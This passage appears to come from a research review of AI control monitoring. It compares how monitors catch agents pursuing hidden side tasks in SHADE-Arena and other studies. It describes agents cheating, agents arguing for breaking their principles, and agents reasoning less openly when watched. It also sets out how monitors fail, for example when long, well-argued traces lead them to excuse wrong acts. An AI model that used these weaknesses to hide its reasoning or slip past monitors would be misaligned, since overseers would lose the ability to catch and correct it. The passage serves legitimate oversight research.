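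Like any chain of monitors, the two-model method depends on what the first model passes on. That model, the extractor, still has to judge what is suspicious. The problem in SHADE-Arena was that the extractor fairly often considered the side task harmless or made up an excuse for it, and so left out the most suspicious passages. Aether suggests using several extractors, since one clear quote may be enough to raise an alarm. If each of three extractors left out the key passage 30% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would leave it out less than 3% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if the extractors tended to accept the same excuses, because their errors would then coincide more often.

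Some filters leave less of this judgement to the extractor. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues had one model keep a neutral record of relevant facts, such as payments and the user's limits on them, and another judge it. This largely restored the difference in scores between violating and innocent runs on transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. But the neutral wording sometimes hid from the judge how serious a pattern of payments was, and the weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex cases.

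Developers also have to specify what a filter should keep. In Xu's tests on leaked information, a comparison limited to the requested field detected 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response. Comparing the whole response detected 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but also flagged 75.7% of clean responses. Developers can filter narrowly if they know what kind of misbehaviour to expect, but otherwise they have to accept either more misses or more false alarms.

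### Why weaker monitors gain more from filtering

In every comparison in the January study, switching from the full transcript to extract-and-evaluate helped GPT-4.1-mini, the less capable monitor, more than it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If this holds for other models, filtering would become more valuable as the capability gap between agents and monitors grows, because small monitors would have to read longer and better-argued traces.

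However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the agent, so the stronger monitor was reading transcripts from a copy of itself. It may have handled the full transcript better because it was more capable, or because it was familiar with how the agent writes. Testing a third model as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet would help to separate these explanations.

Tu and colleagues compared more judges on the same material. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Each judge then decided whether the answers were correct, with and without seeing Qwen's reasoning. The table shows their results converted into catch rates (the share of wrong answers rejected) and false alarm rates (the share of right answers rejected).

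| Judge | Catch rate without and with reasoning | False alarm rate without and with reasoning | g-mean² without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 14% | 16%, 4% | 0.42, 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 70%, 71% | 11%, 17% | 0.62, 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55%, 77% | 9%, 25% | 0.50, 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71%, 92% | 9%, 44% | 0.65, 0.52 |

The reasoning made the weakest judge accept almost every answer, including most of the wrong ones, and made the stronger judges stricter. Tu and colleagues describe the stronger judges' use of the reasoning as partly effective. Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but a stricter judge was bound to score higher because most of the answers were wrong. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on g-mean². A monitor that rejected 44% of innocent work would be useless in deployment, where most runs are innocent.

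The quality of the argument mattered too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge, even the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers when shown the reasoning. The judges saw the same answers both times, so harder-to-spot mistakes don't explain the increase. A judge that isn't misled by a weak model's arguments may still be misled by a stronger model's.

### Why the trace helps in some studies and hurts in others

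The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because their traces contained different things.

| Study | What the trace mostly contained | Monitor | Transcripts | Effect of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Plans for a side task | Several OpenAI models | Often long | Average catch rate for GPT-5 rose from 52% to 80% |
| Baker and colleagues | Stated intentions to cheat | GPT-4o | Often long | Catch rate rose from 60% to 95% |
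| Howe and Carroll | Arguments for breaking the principles | Llama 3 8B | Short | More reversed verdicts as training went on |
| Howe and Carroll | The same arguments | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Short | At most 2 reversed verdicts in about 60 |
| The January study | Open statements of the side task, with justifications | GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to 40,000 tokens | Excerpts beat the full transcript in seven of eight pairings |

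A trace helps most when it contains information that the actions don't show. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured how often this happens when a misleading hint influences a model. In 55.4% of the cases where the trace acknowledged the hint, the final answer didn't mention it, so a monitor that saw only the answers would have missed the admission. The reverse, an admission in the answer alone, occurred only 0.5% of the time. OpenAI's finding that access to the trace usually helps also comes largely from tests where the monitor has to discover an influence or a plan.

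When the act is already visible, as in Howe and Carroll's experiment, the trace mostly adds reasons to excuse it. Those traces were short, so length wasn't necessary for the reversals. Length can also cause a monitor to fail when the transcript contains no arguments, as happened with the long bank-transfer transcripts. A long, well-argued trace could combine both causes.

An agent may also write differently depending on who it believes will read its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warned that a model might reason less openly if it knew that someone was monitoring its traces. The January study tested this in SHADE-Arena. By default, the agent knew that a monitor would read everything. In another condition, the researchers told it that it had a private scratchpad, then showed the scratchpad to the monitor anyway. Monitors that read the trace did substantially better in this condition, while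 monitors that saw only actions did about equally well in both. Believing the scratchpad was private seems to have made the agent write more openly without changing what it did.

However, a researcher who worked on the original programming runs wrote in a comment on Aether's note that telling the agents about the monitoring had made little difference, and that most models don't seem to believe a user who says their reasoning is visible. If newer models do believe it, monitors will have lower catch rates in deployment than in tests where agents think their reasoning is private.
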